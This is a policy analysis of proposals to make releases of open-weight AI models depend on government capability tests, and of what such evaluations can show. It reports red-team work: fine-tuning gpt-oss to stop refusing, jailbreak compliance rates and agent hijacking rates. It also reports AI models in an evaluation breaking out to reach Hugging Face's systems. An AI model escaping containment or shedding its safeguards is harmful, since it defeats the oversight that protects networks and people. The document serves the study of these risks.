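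Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed California's SB 1047 in September 2024. In his veto message, he objected that the bill regulated models by size and cost, although smaller specialized models might be just as dangerous, and that it did not consider whether a system was used in a high-risk setting. The following year he signed a narrower law, SB 53, which kept disclosure requirements but dropped the condition on release. It requires large developers to publish their safety frameworks and report serious incidents.

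### Concentration of power

The coalition argued that a world with only a few advanced closed models would have single points of failure. If one provider suffers a breach, raises its prices or makes an error that outsiders cannot detect, it affects everyone who relies on that provider. An essay in Fortune (2026) applied the argument to governments. When the United States suspended access to Mythos, companies and governments abroad worried that one country could cut off technology they used. Canada has since made open-source AI a priority in its national strategy.

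Once a Canadian ministry has downloaded a model's weights, no government can disable its copy. This permanence worries Anthropic, but for the ministry it is the main attraction of open weights.

The most capable models are the most likely to fail a test of hacking ability, so a release condition would restrict the models that matter most to this argument. If developers could still sell those models through a controlled interface, the government would have helped make the best AI available only from companies that run closed models.

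How much harm this would do depends on how many models fail. Most of the benefits the coalition described come from models well below the frontier. In its letter, the coalition advised organizations to reserve "frontier-scale capability for genuine frontier problems" and to use cheaper, specialized models for everything else. A hospital that summarizes patient records on its own computers loses very little if the government holds back a model that can break into well-defended networks. A bank can still avoid depending on a single supplier by choosing among the open-weight models that passed.

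Tests could even accompany more open releases. *An American Answer to China's Open AI Models*, a paper from the Manhattan Institute, a conservative think tank, proposed protecting leading AI companies from antitrust law so that they could cooperate against security threats and model theft. In return, the companies would publish capable open-weight models on a predictable schedule, after the models passed independent risk evaluations. The institute expects competition among the companies that host these models to push prices toward the cost of computing. The models do not have to be the best in the world for that competition to occur.

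This answer becomes weaker if the threshold stays fixed as models improve. If three models fail in the first year and thirty in the fourth, the open-weight models still available might be years behind, and a few companies selling closed models would supply almost everything worth buying. Officials would need to raise the threshold as networks became better defended, or accept declining competition. Concentration is therefore a strong argument against a low or permanent threshold, but a weaker one against blocking an occasional, exceptionally dangerous model.

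### Defenders, foreign rivals and the tester

Open-weight advocates also warn that restrictions would deprive cybersecurity defenders of useful tools. After an AI agent attacked Hugging Face in July, the company used a Chinese open-weight model to investigate because a closed American model's safeguards hindered the work, according to ECNS's *U.S.' restriction on Chinese open-source models access could risk falling behind rivals* (2026).

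Others expect foreign models to replace any models that American companies cannot publish. The Little Tech Association noted that people can copy published weights across borders at almost no cost, so a national rule might burden American developers without keeping the capability from anyone.

Some people do not trust the government to run the tests fairly. Officials with a secret benchmark and the power to delay releases could favor certain companies or punish a developer for its politics.

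### Cost and delay for small developers

Burak Oktenli, an independent researcher, defended the administration's exemption for open weights in *Trump’s AI exemption isn’t an oversight gap. It’s a national security masterstroke* (2026), an opinion article in the Washington Examiner. Like Mishcon de Reya, he worried that mandatory testing would favor the largest companies, and expected the legal and compliance work to take months.

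Delay is expensive even when the test is free. A startup that spends $3 million a month and has nothing to sell until its model is out would lose $6 million during a two-month review. A company with billions in revenue could easily absorb the same expense, and it would have other products to sell in the meantime.

A rule can also be written in a way that does not suit open-source development. Slater (2026) observed in *Supporting Openness & Safety* that many proposals assume one company develops a product, controls its distribution and can govern what happens afterward. Open-source projects often do not work that way. In recent debates in California, open-source developers persuaded lawmakers to change provisions that did not fit them while keeping the safety goals. Slater regards this as evidence that the problems are solvable, but warns that such changes require technical and legal expertise.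 A volunteer project without a large company's policy department may not learn about a bill until after it has passed.

Lawmakers can remove much of the burden by exempting small developers. Anthropic's framework, for example, would cover only companies with large AI revenues or research budgets. Those limits protect startups more than the framework's computing threshold of 10^25 operations, which a well-funded startup could afford to reach. If one chip performs 4 × 10^14 useful operations per second, a training run of that size takes about 7 million chip-hours and costs roughly $14 million at $2 an hour.

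Lawmakers can also limit how long a review lasts. Representatives Josh Gottheimer and Mike Lawler introduced the American AI Security Act on November 10. According to MeriTalk's *Gottheimer Pushes Mandatory AI Reviews, CISA Resources*, the bill would require developers of covered models to give the NSA access before release, so the agency could check for capabilities that enable serious cyberattacks or help with chemical, biological or radiological weapons. The NSA would have 30 days, extendable by another 30. If it missed the deadline, the developer could release the model. This would prevent a slow agency from delaying a release indefinitely, but an understaffed one could let a dangerous model through by default.

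The bill would also require a review when a developer deploys a model after substantial modification. This would prevent a company with a closed model from getting approval and then adding a dangerous ability, but thousands of people may modify the same open-weight model. If the Commerce Department, which would write the regulations, counted ordinary fine-tuning as a substantial modification, a five-person startup could need the NSA's approval to deploy an adapted version of a model the agency had already reviewed. SB 1047's $10 million threshold for fine-tuning was meant to avoid this kind of result.

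Anthropic has since sent Congress a draft bill that would give the Commerce Department a narrow power to block models. According to Baker Botts' *Anthropic Proposes Its Own AI Safety Bill* (2026), a law firm's summary, the department would have to ask a federal judge in Washington to halt a model. It could ask only if there were a foreseeable, near-term risk of more than $1 billion in damage, or of death or serious injury to more than 50 people, from a biological weapon, a cyberattack or a model escaping its developer's control. Few small developers would come near that standard. One that did would have to pay lawyers to fight a federal department, so even a narrow power would burden a startup more than Google.

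An exemption based on money would still let a small team release a very capable model untested. Being small doesn't justify skipping the test, but it is a good reason for the government to pay for the test and finish it quickly.

### Rules and results that go out of date

National Cyber Director Sean Cairncross said that a regulatory regime would be obsolete within 48 hours. He was talking about regulation in general, not tests for open-weight models, and he wanted a "flexible" framework that encouraged companies and the government to share information, according to The Straits Times. His remark still applies to making release depend on tests, since Congress might spend two years writing a law about abilities that models acquire in two months.

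But Congress does not have to write the test into the law. Since 1962 it has required drug companies to show that new drugs work, and regulators have changed the methods of proof many times. An AI law could forbid the release of models that give substantial help with a mass-casualty attack and let an agency decide how to measure that help. Cairncross's own administration chose this approach in Order 14409, and making the test mandatory would not make it harder to update.

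Making release depend on government tests requires a competent agency to run them, and CAISI may be too small to do so. A rule that covers only models trained with more than 10^25 operations will also gradually miss models it was meant to catch, because better training methods let developers reach the same ability with less computing.

Oktenli wrote that a federal test of the original release could be out of date within days and leave the model with a "misleading government-approved glow." After publication, users can fine-tune a model, connect it to new tools, or quantize it, which means storing its weights less precisely so that it runs on cheaper hardware.

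Oktenli is right that a pass would mislead anyone who treated it as a guarantee. A failing result remains valid for much longer. If the original model can already break into a defended network, everyone who downloads it starts with that ability, and modifications that weaken some copies do not affect the others. A release condition stops only models that fail, so the changes Oktenli describes do not remove the reason for stopping them. Those changes are a reason to test more thoroughly and to avoid overstating what a pass shows.

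A failing result can also go out of date because defenses improve. A model that finds flaws in a common operating system is less dangerous once most users have installed the patches. A release condition could allow for this by giving every refusal an expiry date and letting the developer request a new test.

### Risk in deployed systems

Oktenli also argued that officials who test weights are testing the wrong thing, because a model in a repository has potential but no authority to act, unlike an agent with passwords, a browser and a live network connection. He wanted high-risk deployments to be tested as whole systems, including their tools, permissions and human controls.

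Nvidia and Mozilla have made related arguments about the harness, the software that connects a model to tools and controls what it can see, remember and do. Nvidia wrote that safety depends on other things besides the model, including permissions, logs and guardrails. Mozilla called the harness the layer that matters most and wrote that changing it can affect performance more than switching models. It also reported that users approve AI agents' requests by default up to 93 percent of the time, so asking them for permission may provide little protection.

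Recent accidents support this view. The OpenAI models that reached Hugging Face's systems in July were closed models running in an internal evaluation, set to refuse fewer cyber requests. A rule about publishing weights would not have applied to them, but better isolation might have contained them. A company that gives an AI agent access to its payroll or a power plant's controls learns more from testing the deployed system than from testing the model alone.

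But an attacker chooses how to deploy the model and won't let a regulator inspect the system. Tests of deployments protect people from the mistakes of legitimate operators. They do little about someone who wants the model to cause harm, and a developer of open weights can stop that person only before publication. The distinction between a stored model and an active agent also matters less in biology, because a model that explains how to make a pathogen doesn't need passwords or network access, only someone to read its answer.

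Mozilla's point about harnesses is also a problem for opponents of testing. If better software around a model can raise its performance that much, a weak test result at release may understate what the same weights can do a year later. Evaluators would have to test the model with the best available harness and leave a margin for better ones.

Oktenli accepts that "capability should trigger scrutiny." He wants the government to publish the categories of capability that concern it. He would also encourage open-weight developers to provide evaluations that others can repeat, details of how they trained their models, and digital fingerprints that identify each version of a model. Under his proposal, though, a developer whose evaluation revealed a serious danger could publish the evaluation and the weights on the same day.

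## Positions in between: monitoring, voluntary tests and rewards for release

Oktenli would leave the release to the developer, while Amodei would let the government stop it. People with positions in between want the government to test open-weight models but would not make every release wait for a pass. Some would have officials monitor these models, with the power to restrict them if needed. Others would publish the test results and let developers, hosts and customers decide what to do, or would reward companies for releasing models that pass.

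### Monitoring with a power in reserve

The National Telecommunications and Information Administration (NTIA) recommended monitoring in a July 2024 report. The report responded to President Biden's executive order on AI, which had asked the Commerce Department what to do about powerful models whose weights anyone could download. In the chapter *Restrict the Availability of Model Weights For Dual-Use Foundation Models*, the agency weighed restricting some weights, monitoring them while building the capacity to respond, and accepting or promoting openness.

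NTIA's decision depended on marginal risk, the risk a release adds beyond that already posed by existing models and other technology. Nobody had measured it well. The Johns Hopkins Center for Health Security told the agency that the few small studies in the field had not examined how much a model trained specifically on virology papers would help someone develop a biological weapon. NTIA therefore concluded that the evidence was too weak either to support restrictions in 2024 or to rule them out for the future. It also pointed out that a ban would stop outsiders from studying open models, cutting off some of the evidence needed to decide whether a ban was justified.

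It proposed a process with three steps:

1. Collect evidence about what open and closed models can do, including tests of the best closed models, because open-weight models tend to gain the same abilities later.
2. Compare that evidence with thresholds. For each serious risk, officials would choose indicators, set a threshold for each one and prepare possible responses.
3. Act when a threshold is crossed and the marginal risks substantially outweigh the marginal benefits.

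Suppose officials worry that criminals will use AI to break into hospital networks. Their indicator might be how often the best closed model breaks into a simulated hospital network, and their threshold might be success in half its attempts. Once a closed model reaches the threshold, an open-weight model will probably do the same before long. NTIA called the time between the two events the "policymaking runway" and wanted the government to measure it, because a restriction works best if it is imposed before any open-weight model has the ability.

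The government's possible responses ranged from banning all distribution of a model to allowing access only through a host. NTIA wanted significant evidence of risk before the government imposed either, because both would heavily burden open-weight developers. It also wanted officials to consider measures that do not restrict the weights, such as limiting access to the physical materials needed to make a weapon.

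The agency warned against relying on a model's size. Biden's order defined a dual-use model partly by whether it had tens of billions of parameters. Meta's Llama 3 8B, with 8 billion parameters, fell outside the definition but beat the 70-billion-parameter Llama 2 on several benchmarks.

### What the government did with NTIA's plan

President Trump revoked Biden's order in January 2025. That July the White House published America's AI Action Plan, which encouraged open-weight AI but also called for stronger evaluation of the risks of frontier models, as Arkolith's *Open-Weight AI Letter Turns Policy Into a Cost Fight* notes. The plan left the choice between open and closed release to the developer. It also asked NTIA, which had proposed monitoring open models, to help small and medium-sized businesses adopt them.

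The government did continue to collect evidence. The AI Safety Institute, which NTIA had expected to do much of the testing, became CAISI and has evaluated both closed and open-weight models. CAISI also measures roughly how far open-weight models lag behind the leading ones. Its parent agency, the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), estimated that GLM-5.3, an open-weight model from the Chinese company Z.ai, was about four months behind the leading American systems. Barry's *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber* puts the gap in hacking ability at six to seven months.

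The second step is only partly in place. Order 14409 created a threshold for cyber capability, but the benchmark is classified and the framework reportedly exempts open-weight models. NTIA had wanted the government to decide which of those models needed testing before release, and to publish the results as far as possible. No agency appears to have published the set of risks, thresholds and prepared responses that NTIA described.

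The government has made the least progress on being able to act. NTIA warned in 2024 that it lacked the capacity to monitor many of the risks and respond to them. In June 2026 the House Science Committee advanced a bill to put CAISI into law and authorize its funding, according to Roll Call's *Federal AI security center measure advanced by House Science* (2026). *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer* (Saxena, 2026) reported that none of the AI bills the committee had approved that summer had reached the House floor by September 17.

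Events in 2026 showed how quickly an open-weight model can approach the abilities of a restricted one. Anthropic restricted Claude Mythos Preview in April, and in September it said that GLM-5.3 had produced working attacks in 12 percent of its attempts, compared with 14 percent for Mythos, according to The Straits Times' *Chinese AI model carries out complex cyberattacks in controlled tests, researchers say*. Anthropic has a commercial interest in warning people about open-weight models, but NIST also called GLM-5.3 the most capable open-weight model for cybersecurity to date. Congress moves more slowly. Lawmakers introduced the FRONTIER Act on July 23, and Representative Jay Obernolte, who helped write it, hoped for a first hearing in November, a wait as long as NIST's four-month estimate of the gap between open-weight and leading models.

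People who want binding tests can fairly say that the government has no power ready to use if Congress must first pass a law. Congress could fix this by authorizing an agency in advance to act only after a model crosses a published threshold. Monitoring would then work much as NTIA intended, and it would also amount to a release condition that takes effect only when a model reaches the threshold.

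Supporters of open weights have reason to dislike a government power to block releases, even if it goes unused. The Atlantic Council's *Why banning open-source AI is a bad idea* argues that prosecutors and regulators should "focus on conduct, not code," and notes that earlier alarms over strong encryption and Bitcoin did not lead to outright bans. The article is about a ban on Chinese models, but a reserve power raises a similar worry, because a company about to spend $100 million training an open-weight model would not know whether officials would later let it publish the weights. NTIA also conceded that monitoring can be expensive for small companies and expose their trade secrets.

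Published thresholds would remove much of that uncertainty, because the company could test early versions of its model against them. Prosecution may deter a criminal who fears arrest, but it does little to stop a hacking group in a country that won't extradite its members.

### Publishing results without a veto

A government can also test a model, publish the results and let others decide how to respond. The developer might delay the release or fix the model, customers might choose a different one, and a hospital might patch its systems sooner.

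Companies that host open-weight models could also respond to a worrying report by adding filters or refusing to offer the model. Moonshot's Kimi K3 has 2.8 trillion parameters, according to *How to Beat China and Make AI Safe*, an opinion article in Hindustan Times. Even at half a byte per parameter, the file is 1.4 terabytes, which would fill the memory of about 18 AI chips with 80 gigabytes each, so most people who want to use a model that large will rent access from a host. Publishing reports therefore helps somewhat against casual misuse, but much less against a government or criminal group that can rent the chips. It also helps less with a smaller model such as Muse Spark Open, which runs on two desktop computers.

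Kimi K3 is the best example of testers publishing results before a release. Moonshot offered the model through its own service in mid-July 2026 and promised the weights by July 27. On July 23 the American and British testers published a joint report, NIST's *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026). They had run K3 and other models on ExploitBench, a benchmark that measures whether a model can turn a given software vulnerability into a complete, working attack. Moonshot released the weights anyway. The report came about four days before the promised release, which is too little time for a hospital to patch its network.

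Published results don't seem to have driven many customers away either. In 2025 CAISI reported that DeepSeek's most secure model complied with 94 percent of overtly malicious requests when testers used common jailbreaks, which are prompts written to get around safeguards. The American models tested complied with 8 percent. Agents built on DeepSeek's models were also 12 times as likely, on average, to be hijacked. Yet by April 2026 Chinese companies handled more than 45 percent of weekly traffic on OpenRouter, a service that sends developers' requests to many models, according to the Manhattan Institute. Chinese open-weight models had peaked at nearly 30 percent in 2025. The two figures do not measure quite the same thing, but neither suggests that customers left. The models were cheap, and many customers may not have cared how they handled malicious requests.

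The results may have mattered more to governments. A Department of Homeland Security order barring DeepSeek from federal civilian systems became public in October 2026, although it is unclear how much CAISI's findings contributed to it. On November 20 a joint investigation by the House Homeland Security Committee (2026) and the House select committee on China cited NIST's assessment of GLM-5.3 in warning about Chinese models. The committees wanted to ban Chinese models from all federal systems and from sensitive functions in critical infrastructure, according to Yeni Şafak's *Lawmakers urge ban on Chinese AI models in US systems*. Mint's *Chinese AI models powered SpaceX-owned Cursor* reported that the coding company Cursor told the committees it would explore phasing out Chinese open-weight models, but gave geopolitical risk as its reason.

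Supporters of binding tests see K3 as an example of the problem with relying on publicity. Third Way, a center-left think tank, wants a mandatory, independent review to establish whether a frontier model is safe before release. A public report might even help attackers choose which model to download, although they could learn much of the same information from private benchmarks.

Liability could put some pressure on developers without giving officials a veto. OpenAI's proposal would require a CAISI evaluation before release but let the developer go ahead if CAISI missed its deadline. The Institute for Security and Technology wrote in a critique that this requirement is only as strong as CAISI's capacity, and that liability for severe harms is the backstop. If a developer published weights after a government test found dangerous capabilities, and someone used them to attack a hospital, the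 hospital's lawyers could show that the developer had been warned. A large American company would take that seriously, but a foreign startup with no assets in the United States might not.

Supporters of open models have a different complaint, that a government can use test reports to promote its own country's companies. The Open-Source AI Leadership Act, which the House Energy and Commerce Committee has approved, would require the Commerce Department to compare models from foreign adversaries with qualified American open models and publish its findings, according to the Office of Rep. Gabe Evans, the bill's sponsor. *Geopolitics can’t give US the AI open-source ecosystem it seeks*, an article in the Chinese state-run newspaper Global Times, called this a double standard because the bill promotes American models while requiring regular announcements about the risks of foreign ones. The newspaper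 has an obvious interest in saying so, but a software company in Brazil might reasonably share its suspicion.

Officials can answer this by running the same tests on American models and publishing enough detail for others to repeat them. The 2025 study partly did this. It found that OpenAI's gpt-oss resisted hijacking at least as well as every DeepSeek model, so a customer could use the results to choose a safer open model. But the government currently decides whether to publish, and the Associated Press has reported that CAISI stopped publishing its research. Anyone who wants to rely on published tests instead of a veto should support a law that requires publication.

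### Antitrust protection in return for tested releases

In an October 2026 proposal for the Manhattan Institute, Arpit Gupta, Brandon Fuller and Sean Speer suggest giving AI companies antitrust protection in exchange for regular releases of tested open-weight models. The leading companies already want Congress to grant that protection.

Antitrust law forbids competitors to collude, for example on prices, and AI companies worry that it could also be used against them for cooperating on security. In *Enabling Frontier Lab Collaboration to Mitigate AI Safety Risks*, Felstead (2025) argued that joint safety testing and shared information could reduce catastrophic risks, but that fear of antitrust scrutiny may prevent both. According to the online law journal Just Security, the law is so unclear that companies' lawyers do not let researchers contact counterparts at other companies directly about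 security problems.

The protection would be a safe harbor, a legal provision that shields a company from liability if it meets certain conditions. The Manhattan Institute's *New Policy Memo* explains that companies that claimed it would have to make the releases. The memo argues that a predictable schedule matters because American open releases are now one-off events, and businesses can't plan around them. The leading companies don't publish even their older models, partly because they fear distillation.

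This is also a release condition, though a company would accept it voluntarily. A company that claims the safe harbor agrees to publish only models that pass. It could still publish without a test if it gave up the antitrust protection, whereas MacCarthy's rule would make it illegal to publish a model that failed.

The authors acknowledge that only a narrow range of models would be suitable. A model has to be strong enough to compete with Chinese alternatives, safe enough to publish and no threat to the intellectual property of existing companies. There might be no such model. If evaluators failed every model that matched Mythos Preview at writing exploits, an American model good enough to beat GLM-5.3 at programming might well fail too. The opinion article in Hindustan Times suggests building an American open-weight model and removing its dangerous capabilities before release. That would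 require developers to make a model excellent at writing software but poor at attacking it.

The test also creates awkward incentives. A company that sells access to closed models may not want to publish anything. If a failed test excused it from publishing but let it keep the safe harbor, it could submit a model it expected to fail. If it lost the safe harbor when its model failed, it would press the evaluator for a pass. Congress could reduce both problems by requiring the company to submit a less capable model within, say, 90 days of a failed test.

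Those who worry about irreversible releases can object that the government would be rewarding companies for making more of them. They can also object to making safety cooperation conditional on release. If Felstead is right that cooperation reduces catastrophic risk, it makes little sense to deny it to a company that keeps its weights closed because they are dangerous. Congress could let every company share warnings about attacks and reserve broader protection for those that publish their weights. But the more cooperation it allowed without requiring release, the less reason companies would have to publish.

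Supporters of open weights might object that the proposal weakens competition law for the largest companies and gets only their second-best models in return. A narrow safe harbor would help, since it could cover security and distillation while leaving agreements about prices or release dates illegal. The public would also benefit from competition among the companies that host the published models.

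A startup would probably value computing power more than antitrust protection. The House committees recommended a national open-weight initiative that would combine public computing power, shared evaluation infrastructure and lawful access to American frontier models for training. Congress could make that help conditional too, giving a startup computing time if it agreed to have its model tested before publishing the weights.

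Lawmakers could require releases instead of rewarding them. *Require Frontier AI Labs To Release Small "Analog" Models* (2025) proposes requiring any company that releases a frontier model to also publish a much smaller one, distilled from it and trained with the same data and objectives, so that outside researchers can study it. Companies would have to comply, whereas they could decline the antitrust safe harbor in the Manhattan Institute's proposal. A company that expected to lose $300 million a year in sales to a free version of its own model would accept the safe harbor only if it valued antitrust protection at more than that.

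## What a capability evaluation can establish about an open-weight model

NTIA's monitoring plan, MacCarthy's ban on models that fail and the Manhattan Institute's safe harbor all rely on someone being able to find out what a model can do before its weights become public. Evaluators can often show that a model has a dangerous ability, but it is much harder to show that it lacks one, especially when other people can keep experimenting with the weights after the test.

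### Choosing an attacker

An evaluation begins with a threat model, a description of who might misuse the model, what they would try to do and what resources they would have. Testers who worry about a lone amateur might give the model a few hours and ordinary software. If they worry about a foreign intelligence service, they should assume skilled programmers, millions of dollars of computing time and a year to prepare. The same model could fail with the amateur's resources and succeed with the intelligence service's, so a regulator can learn very little from a score without knowing which attacker the testers had in mind.

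Zhang (2026), in *Toward a Threat Actor Profiling Taxonomy for Pre-Release Risk Management*, argues that developers often leave their assumptions about the attacker vague. Zhang proposes that testers record six things about the attacker before they start: technical skill, knowledge of the subject, organization, infrastructure, money and time. Medical researchers publish their plans before a trial for a similar reason, to keep themselves from choosing the most convenient analysis once they have seen the results.

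With open weights, one capable attacker can also equip many weak ones. Most people could not strip the safeguards from a frontier model, but they could download a copy that a professional team had already stripped. In *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework*, Tse, Galeev and colleagues (2026) therefore recommend judging an open-weight model by what a well-resourced actor could get out of it. They would also set a lower threshold for treating an ability as dangerous in an open-weight model than in a closed one. Some of them work for Z.ai, which publishes the GLM models, so the standard would apply to their own company.

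### Access, and what a government tester can add

Tse and colleagues want auditors of open-weight models to have full access to the weights before release, so that they can train the model further and inspect its internal calculations while it runs, as attackers will be able to do after release.

A government that tests a model only after its weights are published gets the results when copies are already circulating. Z.ai released GLM-5.2 on June 16, 2026, and CAISI (2026) finished its assessment on July 8, when copies had been circulating for three weeks. Z.ai was more cautious with GLM-5.3. The company says it let vetted security partners evaluate the model in controlled settings, then widened access, and published the weights only after the safety evaluations were complete.

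A government can ask for early access on behalf of the public, and it may know things that private testers don't. The NSA should know better than a university laboratory how foreign hackers get into American networks and which defenses stop them, so it can build a more realistic test. Biologists with security clearances can ask a model about the specific steps that would stall a weapons program. Nobody should publish those questions as a benchmark, because an attacker would learn what to work on from the questions alone.

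Secrecy also keeps a test's questions out of training data. A model that has seen the answers during training can score well even if it can't solve new problems of the same kind. But developers and outside scientists can't check a secret test for mistakes. The benchmark under Order 14409 is classified, so nobody outside the government can tell how well it uses what the NSA knows.

### How hard the evaluators try

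Even when evaluators have full access to a model, its score depends on elicitation, which includes letting the model work for long enough. Evaluators usually limit the number of tokens (fragments of words) the model can read and write, and they record a failure when it reaches the limit, even if it was close to an answer.

In *How Inference Compute Shapes Frontier LLM Evaluation* (2026), McFadyen, Jorgensen and colleagues measured how much the token limit affects results. They tested up to 12 models on seven benchmarks, including two from UK AISI on hacking, with limits roughly 10 to 1,000 times higher than usual. On Humanity's Last Exam, a set of difficult questions from many academic fields, they raised the limit from 64,000 tokens to 5 million. They also let models try again after a wrong answer and replaced the early part of a long session with a summary so that the model could keep going.

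Scores rose substantially on hacking, research mathematics and several other benchmarks, though much less on some. Newer models usually solved harder tasks at the high limits, and solved them more reliably. Evaluators who keep the same modest limit every year will therefore tend to underestimate each new generation by more than the last. McFadyen and colleagues compared the usual practice to testing a human expert under severe time pressure.

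The researchers deliberately kept their methods simple and did not tailor them to any benchmark, so a determined attacker could probably do better. A test with a low resource limit is still useful because it shows roughly what someone with little money could achieve, while a test with a high limit is more informative about a criminal group or a government. A release condition for open weights has to take account of both, because everyone gets the same weights.

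Evaluators also need to test the version that will be released. UK AISI received two versions of Mythos Preview from Anthropic, and the later one was the first model to complete both of the institute's simulated networks. If a developer keeps training a model after the government has tested it, the result may no longer apply. Tse and colleagues would require new tests after any material change in the training, the model's design, its tools or the developer's release plans.

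### OpenAI's worst-case study of gpt-oss

Most developers test the model they intend to release. An attacker who has the weights can change the model before using it, so evaluators need to make some of the same changes and test the result. *Estimating Worst-Case Frontier Risks of Open-Weight LLMs* (Wallace, Watkins and colleagues, 2025) describes how OpenAI did this before it published gpt-oss in August 2025.

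Researchers testing gpt-oss imagined an attacker with strong technical skills, access to good training infrastructure, the ability to collect specialized data and a computing budget of at least a million dollars. This attacker could not build a comparable model from scratch but could do a lot of further training on an existing one. Acting as this attacker, the researchers trained gpt-oss to stop refusing requests. They then made one version as good as they could at biology and another at hacking, and never released either.

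Further training brought the model's refusal rate close to zero without hurting its general ability. On a test of long-form questions about the stages of producing a biological threat, the version OpenAI planned to release scored zero because it refused to answer. The adapted version scored higher than OpenAI's estimate for human experts, which was about 20 percent. An evaluator who tested only the release version could have concluded that the model lacked the knowledge to answer.

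The adapted model did worse than experts, however, at finding mistakes in laboratory protocols. It scored one point higher than o3, a closed OpenAI model, on one of the company's four biology tests and lower on the other three. SecureBio, a nonprofit that works on biological risks, helped run four more tests, on which gpt-oss performed about as well as o3 on average. It scored roughly three to five points higher than DeepSeek's R1.

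The hacking results were weaker still. Further training raised the score on professional-level exercises only slightly, within the margin of error. OpenAI also tested the models on five simulated networks, four easy and one of medium difficulty, and expected a cybersecurity professional to be able to solve all of them. Every model scored zero without hints. The adapted model failed mostly because of ordinary mistakes, such as managing time badly, misusing tools and giving up on promising approaches too soon.

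OpenAI compared these results with the "High" threshold in its safety policy, which a model reaches in biology if it can give novices meaningful help in creating a known threat. OpenAI's *gpt-oss-120b & gpt-oss-20b Model Card* (2025) reports that the company's internal safety advisory group concluded that even the adapted model did not reach the High threshold in biology, chemistry or cyber operations.

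The study is a much better basis for a decision than a test of refusals, but Wallace and colleagues acknowledged its limits. Their specialized training data was small and patchy, and they gave the model only basic tools. A better harness might have helped with the kind of mistakes that held gpt-oss back on the networks. They also did not adapt the competing open-weight models in the same way, so they probably underestimated what an attacker could already do with those models.

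A government would find it hard to repeat the study on another company's model, because Wallace and colleagues used OpenAI's own training system, which is among the best in the world. CAISI could rent the chips, but it would also need engineers who can get similar performance from a model, or it would have to ask the developer to do the work and then check the results itself. A developer that wants to release its model has little incentive to make it look as dangerous as possible.

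### Question sets and CAISI's test of DeepSeek V4 Pro

Question sets are the cheapest kind of test because an evaluator can give dozens of models the same questions and score the answers automatically. CAISI (2026) used nine benchmarks of this general kind to evaluate DeepSeek V4 Pro in April, although some required the model to write software or solve a hacking exercise with tools.

The agency ran the weights on rented chips with the settings DeepSeek recommended. To check that it had set the model up properly, it reproduced one of DeepSeek's own published scores. It had also committed itself to its list of benchmarks beforehand, so it could not pick the ones that made the Chinese model look bad. Some of its results were:

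| Benchmark | What it tests | DeepSeek V4 Pro | Opus 4.6 | GPT-5.5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CTF-Archive-Diamond | Difficult hacking exercises | 32% | 46% | 71% |
| PortBench | Rewriting software in another programming language | 44% | 60% | 78% |
| SWE-Bench Verified | Fixing faults in real software | 74% | 79% | 81% |
| GPQA-Diamond | Advanced science questions | 90% | 91% | 96% |
| OTIS-AIME-2025 | Competition mathematics | 97% | 92% | 100% |

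On well-known science and mathematics questions, CAISI's results support DeepSeek's claim that its model is roughly level with Opus 4.6. The model scores lower than Opus 4.6 on PortBench, which CAISI built and has not published, and on the hacking exercises, where CAISI estimated the model's score from a sample of the tasks. A developer's choice of benchmarks can therefore make a model look months more advanced than it is. In a safety review, a developer would instead be tempted to choose benchmarks that make its model look less capable.

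CAISI then combined the results into a single number for each model, using a method that psychologists developed for exams. It assigns each model *i* an ability *θ<sub>i</sub>* and each task *j* a difficulty *δ<sub>j</sub>*, and assumes that the chance of success is

*p<sub>ij</sub>* = 1 / (1 + e<sup>−(*θ<sub>i</sub>* − *δ<sub>j</sub>*)</sup>).

A computer finds the model abilities and task difficulties that best fit all the results. On CAISI's ability scale, DeepSeek V4 Pro scored 800, Opus 4.6 scored 999 and GPT-5.5 scored 1,260. A model that scores 200 points higher than another has about three times the odds of solving a given task. If DeepSeek's model solves a task half the time, Opus 4.6 should solve it about three times in four and GPT-5.5 more than nine times in ten. CAISI based its estimate of an eight-month gap on these scores.

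That figure is an average over five equally weighted subjects, including hacking. CAISI published separate comparisons for GLM-5.2, which was similar overall to GPT-5.2, a model six months older, but matched Opus 4.6, a model four months older, in hacking. An official deciding whether a model is too dangerous to publish should use the score for the danger in question, since a low score on abstract puzzles doesn't make a model safer.

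CAISI also did not adapt DeepSeek's model the way OpenAI had adapted gpt-oss, and it limited the hacking exercises to 1 million weighted tokens. That limit isn't directly comparable with the 50 million tokens that McFadyen and colleagues allowed, because CAISI counts some tokens more heavily than others. Its nine benchmarks included science questions but no test of whether the model could help with biological weapons. The evaluation is good evidence about how DeepSeek's model compares with others under equal conditions, but CAISI did not design it to find the most harm that someone could do with the weights.

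CAISI found that GLM-5.2's safeguards blocked fewer sensitive biology questions than those of the American comparison models. This measures how often the model answers such questions, which is useful to a company choosing a chatbot. It matters much less for deciding whether to release weights because, as CAISI pointed out, users who run the model themselves can get around the safeguards.

### The 32-step network and Kimi K3

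Simulated tasks come closer to an actual attack. UK AISI uses a simulated corporate network called The Last Ones, which has about 20 computers in four sections. The model starts with a foothold inside the network and must complete 32 steps to reach its objective. The institute estimates that a human expert would need about 20 hours to do this.

Step counts show evaluators partial progress that a pass-or-fail result would hide. UK AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* (2026) reports that GLM-5.2 got about as far as Opus 4.5, which was released nearly seven months earlier. DeepSeek V4 Pro did not get as far as Sonnet 4.5. On 70 shorter tasks that each test a particular hacking skill, the two open-weight models did relatively better, trailing the leading closed models by four to five months.

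UK AISI considers the network results weaker evidence about the gap because they come from fewer tests. It also can't always tell whether a model gets stuck because it lacks a hacking skill or because it can't keep a long plan on track. The distinction matters for open-weight models because someone could later write a harness that keeps track of the plan. UK AISI says it probably underestimated the open-weight models slightly, since it made no special effort to elicit their best performance.

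The joint American and British assessment of Kimi K3 used the same network, along with ExploitBench. The agencies could run only selected tests because of how Moonshot was hosting the model. NIST reported that K3 reached step 17 on average, compared with step 11 for GLM-5.2 and 28.5 for the most capable American models. K3 completed the whole attack in one of its 10 attempts. Closed models had done so before, the best of them in 6 or 7 of 10 attempts.

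ExploitBench tests models on 41 real flaws in the software that runs web pages in the Chrome browser. The most serious result is getting the target computer to run the attacker's own code. K3 never achieved this, while the leading models did so for 20 of the 41 flaws on average. Yet K3 could take over a small simulated company. A government that had used only the simulated company test would have thought K3 more dangerous than one that had used only ExploitBench.

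NIST concluded that K3 can attack small, weakly defended company networks on its own once someone has given it initial access and told it to attack. The test used a simulated network with no staff trying to stop the intruder, no penalty for setting off alarms, and a route to the objective that its designers had deliberately left. A hospital with a good security team would be harder to attack than this network, though one with old software and nobody on duty at night might not be.

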